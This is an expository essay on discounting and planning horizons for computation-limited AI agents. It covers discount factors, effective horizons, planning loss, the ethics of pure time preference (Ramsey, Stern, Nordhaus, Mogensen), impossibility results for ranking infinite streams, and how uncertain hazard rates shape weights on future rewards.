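# Discounting and planning horizons for AI agents with limited computation

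## The decisions behind an agent's view of the future

Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare investments whose returns fall in different years, and computer scientists use it to specify how much an artificial agent should weigh immediate rewards against later ones. A planning horizon is the number of steps ahead an agent calculates before it acts. Both matter for any agent that must maximise a total over time, such as the welfare of a population or the profit of a firm. The total may extend indefinitely, but the agent's knowledge and computing time are limited. Such an agent can neglect the future because of its objective, its beliefs, or its limited time to compute. These causes may produce the same behaviour, but each needs a different repair.

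### Agents, policies and value

An agent is whatever makes the decisions, such as a robot, a trading program or software that answers letters. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that collects mail, fetches coffee and tidies a laboratory. At each step the robot is in some state (its location, whether mail is waiting, whether it is carrying any) and takes an action, such as moving to the next room. The result can be random. For example, a move might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the robot where it was. The designer also assigns numerical rewards. In one version the robot receives 10 units for each step on which no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and it loses 1 for every action except staying put.

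States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the time of day matters, the designer can add it to the state, but this leaves more states to reason about.

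A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state the agent can be in. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The value function gives that expected sum for each starting state under a given policy.

Over an unlimited future, a plain sum of rewards cannot rank one unit per step against two units per step, because both add up to infinity. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes another problem. An agent earns nothing until it first takes a certain action, at step k, and then it earns a single reward of (k−1)/k, so acting later always earns slightly more. If the agent lives for m steps, the best policy is to wait until step m. In the limit as m grows, the best policy becomes never acting, which earns zero.

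### From a discount factor to a horizon

The usual solution is to multiply r_t, the reward at step t, by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of Σ γ^t r_t. This gives Hutter's procrastinating agent a reason to stop waiting, and at γ = 0.9 its best time to act is step 4. Discounting also makes the infinite sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), a bound that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds into its definitions.

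The discount rate is the proportional fall in weight per unit of time, which for a single step is 1−γ. At γ = 0.95, a reward loses 5% of its weight with each step of delay. Some authors, including Boutilier and colleagues, call γ itself the "discount rate". Economists call discounting at a constant rate exponential, and mathematicians call it geometric. How strongly a given γ discounts the future depends on how long a step lasts. If each step is a day, even a discount factor as high as 0.99 leaves a reward a year away with under 3% of its weight.

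The quantity 1/(1−γ) also serves as a rough planning horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Chen and colleagues call it the effective horizon and explain that it is proportional to the number of steps in which a reward loses half its weight. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. The share of the total weight that lies H or more steps ahead is γ^H, so at each of these three values more than a third of the weight lies beyond 1/(1−γ). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead defines the horizon as the smallest number of steps that leaves no more than a chosen small share η of the weight beyond it. For η = 1% and γ = 0.99, that is 459 steps. Hutter uses a share of one half, which gives 14 steps at γ = 0.95.

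### A worked choice

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A gives 10 units now. Option B gives nothing until step 11, then 1 unit at every step forever.

At γ = 0.9, a stream of 1 unit per step starting now would be worth 10, the same as A. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses this sum as an example. Option B is the same stream starting eleven steps later, so each unit is multiplied by an extra factor of γ^11, and the total value is γ^11/(1−γ), or about 3.1. The table repeats the calculation for other discount factors. Its last column shows how many steps ahead a planner must look for B to overtake A, if it counts everything beyond that point as zero.

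| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Value of B | Choice on the full sum | Look-ahead needed to prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.1 | A | none is enough |
| 0.95 | 20 | 11.4 | B | 52 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 | 89.5 | B | 22 steps |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | B | 21 steps |

By its own objective, the agent should choose A when the discount factor is below about 0.946 and B when it is above. A planner that looks only 10 steps ahead and assigns no value to anything later picks A in every row, even the last, where the objective has no discounting, because all of B's payments come after those 10 steps.

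Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, report that planners which search a tree of possible futures usually turn γ into a number of steps by taking 1/(1−γ). This horizon can be too short. In the row for 0.95, it is 20 steps, within which the planner finds only 4.6 of B's 11.4 units. It therefore picks A, although B is worth more under the full discounted objective. The loss is a modest 1.4 units, and a planner can avoid it by adding an estimate of the remaining value at the point where the search stops, as chess programs do.

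### Why an agent might take option A

An agent may choose A because its objective gives later rewards less weight. If its designer chose γ = 0.9 to express what matters, then B is worth 3.1 under that objective, and more data or a faster computer won't change that. Part of the weighting may be pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, not because of risk, growth or ignorance. Changing the agent's choice requires changing its objective, and whether to do so is an ethical question.

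The agent may instead value every step equally but be unsure that later steps will happen. Suppose the process has a 10% chance of ending at each step, as when a robot can break down, an example Boutilier and colleagues mention. The chance that it is still running at step t is 0.9^t, and the expected total from B is again 3.1. The risk need not be constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) derives the rule that, for any distribution of task lengths, the weight on a step equals the probability that the task lasts at least that long, though its analysis requires the expected length to be finite. Reducing the risk, or estimating it more accurately, can change the value of B without changing what the agent values. If good maintenance cuts the risk to 1% per step, B rises to 89.5.

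Doubt can have this effect even if it doesn't grow with delay. At γ = 0.95, a one-in-eight chance that B's reward never arrives is enough to make the agent choose A. An agent with poor forecasts can therefore look impatient even when its objective is patient.

The calculation may also stop too soon. Value iteration, a standard method of planning in an MDP, begins with a guess at the value of every action in every state, often zero. Each sweep replaces every guess with the immediate reward plus γ times the current guess for the best action in the next state, so information moves back one step per sweep. After eleven sweeps from zero, the estimate for B is still zero, because the first payment doesn't affect it until the twelfth. Chen and colleagues show that the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 requires about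 ten times as many sweeps, each covering every state. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, observes that planners often use a shorter horizon than the problem specifies in order to save computation, and risk worse plans by doing so. Raising γ doesn't help an agent that stops too soon. It needs to look further ahead, or to have a decent estimate of the rewards beyond the point where it stops.

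These causes can also combine. Either a 3% discount per step or a 3% chance of the process ending at each step alone leaves B worth about 23.8. Together they give a factor of 0.941 per step and leave B worth 8.7, so the agent takes A. A designer who accounts for breakdowns in both γ and the transition probabilities counts them twice, which makes the agent undervalue later rewards.

The value of γ alone does not show why an agent discounts future rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore interpret γ as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep the infinite sum finite. In practice, γ may have no interpretation at all. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) says that there is often no principled way to choose γ for a given problem, and that people settle for an arbitrary value that seems large enough.

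### Judging with one discount factor and planning with another

The discount factor in an agent's objective and the one in its planning calculation are easily confused unless they have separate names. The evaluation discount factor is part of the true objective and is used to judge the agent's conduct. The planning discount factor is a setting in the planning calculation, and it may be lower. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction, calling the second the "guidance" discount factor, and measure the effect of a mismatch as planning loss. Planning loss is the largest gap, across all states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy computed with the planning factor, when both are scored in the true environment with the evaluation factor.

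In the worked example, suppose the evaluation discount factor is 0.99 and the planning discount factor is 0.9. The planner values B at 3.1 units and takes A. Under the true objective, A is worth 10 units and B is worth 89.5, so this choice loses 79.5 units. A designer may still have good reason to plan with the lower discount factor, because it saves computation and can produce better policies when the agent's model is based on little data.

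A small change in the discount factor γ can have a large effect on an agent's performance. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two agents in problems where the true state is hidden and the agent can make observations before committing to a decision. One agent plans for reward alone, and the other also values information. At γ = 0.9 they behave identically on a diagnosis task and a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs), because discounting cuts the horizon below the number of observations needed to resolve the uncertainty. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking agent's success rate is higher by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on the bandit. Most of the change comes between γ = 0.95 and 0.99, as 1/(1−γ) rises from 20 to 100. The sensitivity depends on the problem, since γ made almost no difference on a third task where the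 agents had only one way of observing.

A discounted sum is also only one of the criteria in common use:

- A finite-horizon criterion adds up the expected rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignores the rest.
- A discounted criterion adds up all expected rewards, each multiplied by γ^t.
- An average-reward criterion takes the expected reward per step in the long run.

With a horizon of 10 steps, the finite-horizon criterion selects A. The average-reward criterion selects B, and would do so even if A's reward were a million units, because a single reward averages to zero over an endless future. Kaelbling and colleagues built an example in which each of the three criteria selects a different action. Over five steps, the first action yields 6 units and the other two yield nothing. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the three actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly ahead.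 The average-reward criterion selects the third, which averages 11 units per step.

Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, which approaches the long-run average as γ nears 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) relies on this connection between the discounted and average criteria. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the problem. According to *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, the horizon has to exceed the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer affects where the process is, and that is hard to estimate. In its experiments, the popular choice of γ = 0.99 gave low rewards compared with the best achievable.

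### The order of the decisions

A designer should first decide how the objective weighs benefits at different times, because every later shortcut is judged against this evaluation discount factor. Next, the designer should model the chances that a benefit will fail to arrive separately, so that evidence can revise them. The designer can then check whether the resulting weights are time-consistent, meaning that an agent that learns nothing unexpected still prefers its earlier plan, and whether the plan also holds up when the agent acts for several principals (the people or groups it works for).

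It makes sense to choose a planning horizon only at this point, because the right one depends on how far the designer can trust the model. The designer can then divide a limited computing budget among the remaining calculations. The finished agent needs to be tested for short-horizon bias, a systematic tendency to favour near-term gains more than its stated objective warrants. If the agent is a language model, the designer may have to infer its patience from its choices. How patient the agent should be depends on the answers to all of these questions, although in practice designers often start by setting the discount factor to 0.99.

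## Whether the objective itself should favour the near future

Before choosing an evaluation discount factor, a designer must decide whether a benefit should count for less only because it comes later. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for more than a century, mostly with governments in mind. Much of the confusion comes from using "discounting" for both welfare and goods.

### Discounting welfare and discounting goods

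An extra pound adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. So if people a century from now are richer than people today, a planner who cares about everyone equally still has a reason to discount future goods. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, distinguished discounting goods from discounting welfare. Someone who can borrow or lend at 5% must be equally pleased with £100 now and £105 next year, but may value next year's welfare just as highly as this year's.

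The Ramsey rule joins the two:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for goods, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the welfare they get from an extra pound, and at η = 2 it cuts that welfare to a quarter. When consumption grows at rate g, the welfare from an extra pound therefore falls at rate ηg, and pure time preference adds δ to the discount rate. r can also be negative. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, point out that climate change could make later generations poor enough for extra goods to be worth more to them than to us. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, η = 2 and δ = 0.1%, then r is −1.9%.

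The best-known dispute over these numbers is between the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, and the economist William Nordhaus. Stern set δ at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the risk of human extinction, and Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. Their discount rates for goods were 1.4% and 4.5%. Subtracting δ leaves an ηg of 1.3% for Stern and 3.0% for Nordhaus. Growth of 1.3% with η = 1 would give Stern's figure, and growth of 1.5% with η = 2 would give Nordhaus's. The table shows what each set of values implies for a benefit 100 years away, and its middle row changes only δ.

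| Values | δ | ηg | r | Weight on welfare in 100 years | Weight on goods in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 90% | 25% |
| Stern's ηg, Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 23% | 6.3% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 23% | 1.2% |

Stern would pay about twenty times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage a century from now. Their difference in pure time preference accounts for a factor of about four, and their difference in the growth term for about five. If Stern and Nordhaus agreed that all generations count equally, more than half of the gap between their discount rates would remain.

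If an artificial agent's reward already measures welfare, γ should include only δ, the rate of pure time preference. A designer who applies Nordhaus's 4.5% discount rate to welfare gets a yearly γ of 0.955 and an effective horizon of 22 years. Nordhaus's rate of pure time preference would give 0.985 and 67 years.

### The case for counting all times equally

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Derek Parfit thought that discounting the effects of our acts by some percentage per year was no better justified than discounting them by some percentage per yard, which nobody thinks acceptable.

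Chichilnisky and colleagues calculate that at a pure time preference of 2% a year, a life that begins 35 years from now counts half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins today. The later person is no less needy, deserving or capable of suffering. Growth can't explain the difference in weight either, since both lives contain the same consumption.

John Rawls, the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, found no grounds for pure time preference, so Stern's position is not unique to the British utilitarian tradition, to which Nordhaus attributed it. The philosopher John Broome also objects that pure time preference makes the weight on a person's welfare depend on when the planner is deciding, so the same planner's earlier and later valuations can conflict.

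These arguments are weaker when all the benefits go to one person. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) argues this from preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they want. If someone wants a pleasure sooner, that preference counts even if it has no deeper justification, as would a preference for a particular basketball team to win. No single person has a preference of this kind about how to divide welfare between generations.

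The justification for discounting is contested even within a single life. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers the argument that you may care less about your distant future because less of you will be around to enjoy it. He concludes that the standard version of this argument supports only a form of discounting that others could exploit. An assistant that manages one person's savings can still account for that person's impatience, but this impatience is no reason to discount the welfare of the person's grandchildren.

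### Partiality to people who are near

The case for zero assumes the planner takes an impartial view. Mogensen questions this assumption in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Some moral reasons depend on a person's relationships. If we may favour our children over strangers, and our grandchildren a little less than our children, then we may give each successive generation somewhat less weight. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

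One of Parfit's two objections to using this idea to defend ordinary discounting was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm, so a discount for kinship couldn't apply to every kind of effect. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because many people would accept diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one stranger but would think it wrong if the one were their own child.

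Parfit's other objection is stronger. We owe some concern to complete strangers, and we shouldn't give our own descendants less. The extra weight that comes from kinship can therefore fade, but only until we weigh our descendants' welfare as we would a stranger's. A constant discount rate breaks this limit. At 1.5% a year, the weight on a person's welfare falls to 1/1,710 after 500 years. To defend that figure by kinship, we would have to value one of our own people above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen regards as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500, so his argument supports a rate that declines towards zero, not a fixed γ below 1.

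Kinship also links us only to our own descendants, so it gives a citizen of a rich country no reason to favour poor strangers alive today over poor strangers born later. Mogensen replies by considering humanity as a whole, for which everyone in the next generation is a child of the group. That may suit a global climate treaty, but it is harder to apply to an artificial agent, which has no children and can only take on the ties of the people it acts for. An agent managing a family trust might have such ties, but a hospital scheduling system probably does not.

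Another argument for favouring the near future is that weighting all times equally can require large sacrifices now. In Ramsey's own illustration, the highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he calls "Bliss", is worth 8 units a year. A family with an income of £500 should save £300 and live on the remaining £200, which gives it 3 units. This follows from his rule that the amount saved times the value of an extra pound should equal the shortfall from Bliss. Here an extra pound is worth 1/60 of a unit, and 300/60 equals 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that £300 was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow inferred that without pure time preference the saving rate would be at least two-thirds, which he called an "unacceptable strain on the present generation".

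These figures depend heavily on η. If all income comes from capital that earns r, saving a share s of income makes consumption grow at s × r. With δ = 0, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ηsr, so the best saving rate is 1/η, which is two-thirds at η = 1.5 but only one-third at η = 3. Keeping η at 1.5 and adding a pure time preference of 1.5%, with r at 5%, lowers the saving rate only to 47%. A planner who thinks it unfair to make a poorer generation sacrifice for a richer one can account for that by choosing a higher η.

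Pure time preference is also too blunt a remedy for excessive sacrifice. It lowers the weight on later people in every decision, including decisions to harm them for a small present gain. A designer who worries about sacrifice can instead directly limit how much the agent may ask of anyone. Discounting for kinship doesn't solve the problem either, as Mogensen concedes, because a large enough future population, even weighted at 1/500, can still outweigh everyone alive today.

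### Reading the rate off people's choices

Nordhaus instead inferred the rate from how people and markets behave. He accused Stern of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". A good practical argument supports this complaint. Suppose a climate project returns 1.4% a year and ordinary investments return 4.5%. After a century, £1 spent on the project has produced about £4, while £1 invested at the market rate has become about £82. People a century from now would be better off with the investment, even if their welfare counts as much as ours.

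The argument is sound if someone will really leave the money invested for them. But it concerns goods, and it also holds at δ = 0. An artificial agent that can invest should include the 4.5% return among the options in its model. It will then reject the inferior project without discounting welfare.

We also cannot infer δ from a market rate alone. With growth of 1.5%, a return of 4.5% fits the Ramsey rule with either δ = 1.5% and η = 2 or δ = 0 and η = 3. Chichilnisky and colleagues add that interest rates result from many individual choices in imperfect capital markets. Unborn people make none of those choices. People's impatience about their own consumption also does not justify discounting someone else's.

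In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked specialists what they would recommend. They identified 627 potential experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals between 2000 and early 2014. From May 2014 they sent these experts a short questionnaire about public projects affecting later generations, with separate questions on δ, η, long-run growth, the risk-free interest rate and the overall discount rate for goods. By November they had 197 usable responses, 185 of them with numbers.

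The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, and 38% of respondents chose a value between 0 and 0.1%. The median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest was 8%. Respondents agreed more about the overall discount rate, which had a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. More than three-quarters of them found 2% acceptable. On average, they thought ethical considerations should get 62% of the weight in setting the rate and forecasts of market returns 38%, and 80% wanted some of both. An expert who relied entirely on market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied entirely on ethics.

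Few of the experts simply applied the Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues combined each expert's own values of δ, η and g, the average result was 3.48%, well above the average recommendation. Experts who commented on uncertainty or environmental scarcity recommended lower rates, which helps explain the difference. The survey is good evidence of what discounting economists accept for public projects, but weaker evidence about the ethics, because the sample was chosen for its publications in economics and a majority view would not settle a moral question. A designer who wants to defer to these experts should use the rate that fits the agent's objective, since the 2% applies to goods and their median rate for welfare is 0.5%.

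### Why zero is hard over an endless future

The arguments so far favour a discount rate of zero when different people live at different times. But a zero rate causes mathematical problems if time never ends, because undiscounted totals can then be infinite. In Arrow's example, for each unit the first generation invests, every later generation receives a small amount α, forever. However small α is, the total gain is infinite, so a larger investment always looks better until the first generation has given up everything. If welfare rises in proportion to goods, a planner with γ = 0.99 would invest only if α were above about 0.0101.

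One response is to ask what conditions a sensible ranking should satisfy, and then work out which rankings satisfy them. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, took this route. He supposed that a planner gives every endless path of consumption a score. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists his five postulates:

- Continuity: a slight change in a path changes its score only slightly.
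- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can change the score.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of two first periods doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of two continuations doesn't depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two paths share the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else one step earlier leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Boundedness: some path scores at least as high as every other, and some path scores at least as low.

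Koopmans proved that these conditions together imply impatience for broad classes of paths, though impatience is not one of them. The reason is easier to see if we also assume that the contributions of different periods add up. Stationarity then implies that a path's score equals the value of its first period, u₀, plus a constant γ times the score of the rest. Applying this step repeatedly gives u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, which is geometric discounting.

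The discount factor γ must be below 1. If γ were 1, the score of a path that repeats the same outcome forever would equal u plus itself, so u would have to be zero. This would hold for every outcome, so no period could affect the score, which would violate sensitivity. If γ were above 1, a tiny change far enough in the future could have an enormous effect on the score, which would violate continuity. Epstein (1983) extended the postulates to uncertain outcomes and obtained stronger results about impatience.

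Arrow considered Koopmans's argument a "crushing answer" to zero discounting. Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that Koopmans set out to describe a consumer planning for himself, for whom some impatience is unobjectionable. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2006), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, grant that Koopmans's conditions seem compelling, but object that the discounting they imply leads to outcomes that are hard to justify. The proof also depends on an infinite horizon, and a discussant of Koopmans's work in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* observed that the difficulty disappears over a finite one.

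Dropping some of the postulates doesn't remove the conflict, which arises even with just two requirements. Strong Pareto requires that a stream count as better if it is higher at some time and lower at none. Anonymity requires that swapping the welfare of any two generations make no difference. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous score satisfies both, as Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) recount in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no score does, even a discontinuous one.

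Strong Pareto and anonymity together require more non-overlapping gaps between scores than the number line can hold. Given a numbered list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, each real number p in that range defines a stream that pays 1 at step n if the nth fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. An improved copy pays 1 at one additional step, so strong Pareto requires a gap between the two scores. If q is larger than p, q's stream pays at infinitely many steps where p's stream does not. It therefore scores higher than even the improved copy of p's stream, if necessary after swapping two of its payoffs, which anonymity allows. Each real number therefore needs its own gap, and the gaps cannot overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer.

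A ranking without scores can satisfy both requirements and still compare every pair of streams. But proving that such a ranking exists requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that an object exists without showing how to construct it. Any such ranking that someone can explicitly describe leaves some pairs unranked, so a programmer can't implement one that compares every pair.

### Ranking endless streams without discounting

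A designer who wants equal treatment therefore has to accept gaps in the ranking, though the gaps left by several criteria are tolerable. Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its running total is never lower than the other's. In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 1 unit per step from step 11, the second option has the higher total from step 21 onwards, so it ranks higher.

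Overtaking can still slightly favour the near future. The rewards 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 whether they start now or one step later. But starting now gives a higher running total at every step, so overtaking ranks the earlier stream strictly higher. The related catching-up criterion treats the two streams as equal because the lead shrinks to zero.

Jonsson and Voorneveld propose limit-discounted utilitarianism. It compares two streams by summing their differences at each step, discounted by a factor γ, and taking the limit as γ approaches 1. If the limit is positive, the first stream is better. The discount for any fixed delay disappears in the limit, so the criterion satisfies anonymity as well as Strong Pareto.

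One stream pays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and another pays 0, 1, 0, 1. The differences are 1, −1, 1, −1, and their discounted sum is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ and so on, which equals 1/(1+γ). This is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so in the limit the first stream is better by half a unit. It is also better under the overtaking criterion, because its running total is always either one ahead or level.

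Some economists think the two streams should tie because each pays 1 half the time, but this conflicts with other reasonable requirements. If the streams tied, stationarity would let us put a 0 in front of both and keep the tie. The first would become 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which is the original second stream, and the second would become 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The original first stream, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., would then tie with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., although it is better at the first step and identical afterwards.

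The limit also ranks some streams that overtaking cannot. Suppose the delayed stream starts with 0.3 as compensation, so that its rewards are 0.3, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The original's running total is then alternately 0.7 ahead and 0.3 behind, so overtaking doesn't rank either stream above the other. Under the limit, the original is ahead by 0.2. The compensation that would make the two streams rank equally under the limit is the original stream's long-run average, here 1/2.

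The criterion still can't compare some streams, though examples take some effort to find. Jonsson and Voorneveld use a stream that gains 1 at steps 4, 12, 48 and loses 1 at steps 6, 24, 120, and so on, with ever longer waits. As γ approaches 1, its discounted sum keeps moving between 3/4 and 1, so the criterion can't compare the stream with a single reward of 0.9 now.

The average-reward criterion ignores any finite gain, so it ranks the endless reward sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … as equal. It also ranks receiving 1 unit at every step as equal to receiving nothing for the first thousand steps and 1 unit at every step after that. If the reward is welfare, an agent using this criterion would have no reason to prevent a thousand steps of misery.

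Blackwell optimality corrects this without requiring a particular γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy maximises the long-run average, and among policies with the same average it also takes finite gains into account, so it chooses 1, 0, 1, 0. A Blackwell optimal policy always exists in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. There are finitely many fixed rules for choosing an action in each state, and as γ varies, the values of any two of them either coincide or cross a finite number of times, so their ranking no longer changes above the last crossing.

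However, the last crossing may be very close to 1. In the choice between 10 units now and the later stream, it is at the 0.946 found earlier. If the immediate payment is 1,000 units, it is at about 0.999.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no value of γ above which the best policy stops changing. Hutter's procrastinating agent does best to act at step 32 when γ is 0.999, and the best step gets later as γ approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for every γ near 1. The overtaking criterion doesn't pick a policy either, because acting one step later is always better. A designer has to fix this by changing the task, for example by setting a deadline.

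### What a designer can write down

For an agent whose decisions affect different people at different dates, the most defensible choice is to measure reward in welfare and set pure time preference to zero. The reward function should account for money mattering less to richer people. The model of what the agent's actions will do should include the return on investment and the chance that people won't be there to benefit. That chance may be enough to keep total expected welfare finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that an undiscounted expected total makes sense if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and each person's welfare has an upper and lower limit.

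If the designer can't justify any end to the process, Blackwell optimality is a better target than an arbitrary γ. In practice the designer can raise γ until the chosen policy stops changing, but this check can mislead. With the immediate payment of 1,000 units, the agent makes the same choice at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.998, but a different one at 0.9995. When the problem is small enough, it is worth calculating the γ at which the choice would change.

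An agent that manages one person's spending can use that person's own discount rate. A trading program whose reward is money can discount it at the rate of return available elsewhere, as long as its model doesn't already include the opportunity to earn that return.

If the people an agent acts for insist on favouring those near them in time, the designer can give a person t years away a weight of a + (1−a)β^t, where β is below 1 and a is the minimum weight owed to anyone. With Mogensen's minimum of 1/500 and β = 0.985, a person 500 years away would count about 1/400 as much as a person today. The weights never fall below a, so they still add up to infinity over an endless future. The discount rate also falls with distance, which can lead the agent to abandon its own earlier plans, and the people it acts for may disagree about both a and β.

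## Turning uncertainty about the future into weights

An agent with no pure time preference can have good reason to give a distant benefit less weight. Something may destroy the benefit before it arrives, or the agent's forecast of it may be mostly noise. A known and constant risk leads to the usual weight γ^t, and an unknown risk leads to weights that fall more slowly. Forecast noise pulls an estimate towards the typical value, which may be above or below the true one.

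### A constant chance of loss

The hazard rate h is the chance per time step that an expected benefit disappears because the agent, the beneficiary or the opportunity ends. If h is the same at every step and the steps are independent, a benefit survives t steps with probability (1−h)^t. A discount factor of γ = 1−h gives the benefit the same weight, as in the earlier example of a process with a 10% chance of ending at each step. At a hazard rate of 1% per step, an agent that earns 1 unit per step until the loss collects 1/h = 100 units on average.

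The probability of surviving several independent hazards is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. If an office robot has a 1% chance per week of breaking down and the office has a 2% chance per week of closing, the robot's work continues through each week with probability 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970.

An agent should discount a reward only for hazards that can destroy that reward. If a robot mends a leaking roof and then breaks down, the roof still keeps the rain out. An agent that discounts every benefit by the chance of its own shutdown will undervalue benefits that outlast it, unless its objective counts only benefits that arrive during its working life.

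Inferring a hazard rate from how impatient people or animals seem is also risky. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, report that mortality alone predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude lower than those observed in humans and animals. A designer who used an observed discount rate as the hazard rate in an agent's model would greatly exaggerate the danger.

### When the hazard is unknown

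Agents rarely know the hazard rate h. Suppose an agent thinks h is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year. The agent needs the chance that the benefit survives, so it should average the two survival probabilities rather than use the average hazard of 3%. The weight on year t is then half of 0.99^t plus half of 0.95^t.

| Years ahead | Weight with the hazard unknown | Constant yearly rate giving the same weight | Weight at a constant 3% | Chance that the hazard is 1%, given survival so far |
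|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 2.8% | 74% | 60% |
| 100 | 19% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 98% |
| 200 | 6.7% | 1.3% | 0.23% | over 99.9% |

The shortcut causes little error over ten years, but over 200 years it understates the weight by a factor of about 30. If the hazard is 5%, the chance of surviving that long is almost zero, so nearly all of the weight comes from the possibility that the hazard is 1%. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about uncertain interest rates and concluded that the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. Peter Sozou applied similar reasoning to uncertain hazards the same year.

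The result requires the hazard to be fixed but unknown to the agent, like a robot's build quality and unlike next year's weather. If a new coin toss each year set the hazard at either 1% or 5%, the chance of surviving any given year would be 97%, and the weight would be exactly 0.97^t.

The agent can also spread its belief over a continuous range of hazards. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or falling curve over positive numbers. With shape a and a second parameter b, the weight on time t is

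S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

and the expected hazard for an agent that has survived to time t is a/(b+t). At a = 1 the weight is 1/(1 + t/b), the hyperbola that psychologists often fit to human choices.

The shape of the belief about the hazard can matter more than its average. A constant hazard of 3% a year gives an expected lifetime of 33 years. A gamma belief with a = 2 and b = 67 has the same expected hazard at the start, but the expected lifetime is 67 years. With a = 1 and b = 33, the expected hazard still starts at 3%, but the expected lifetime is infinite because the belief puts too much probability on hazards close to zero. Schultheis and colleagues prove that the total value is finite if rewards are bounded and a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less and the reward never drops below some positive level. Adding a hazard to an undiscounted objective therefore doesn't guarantee a finite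 total, and the designer also has to check how much probability the agent puts on very small hazards.

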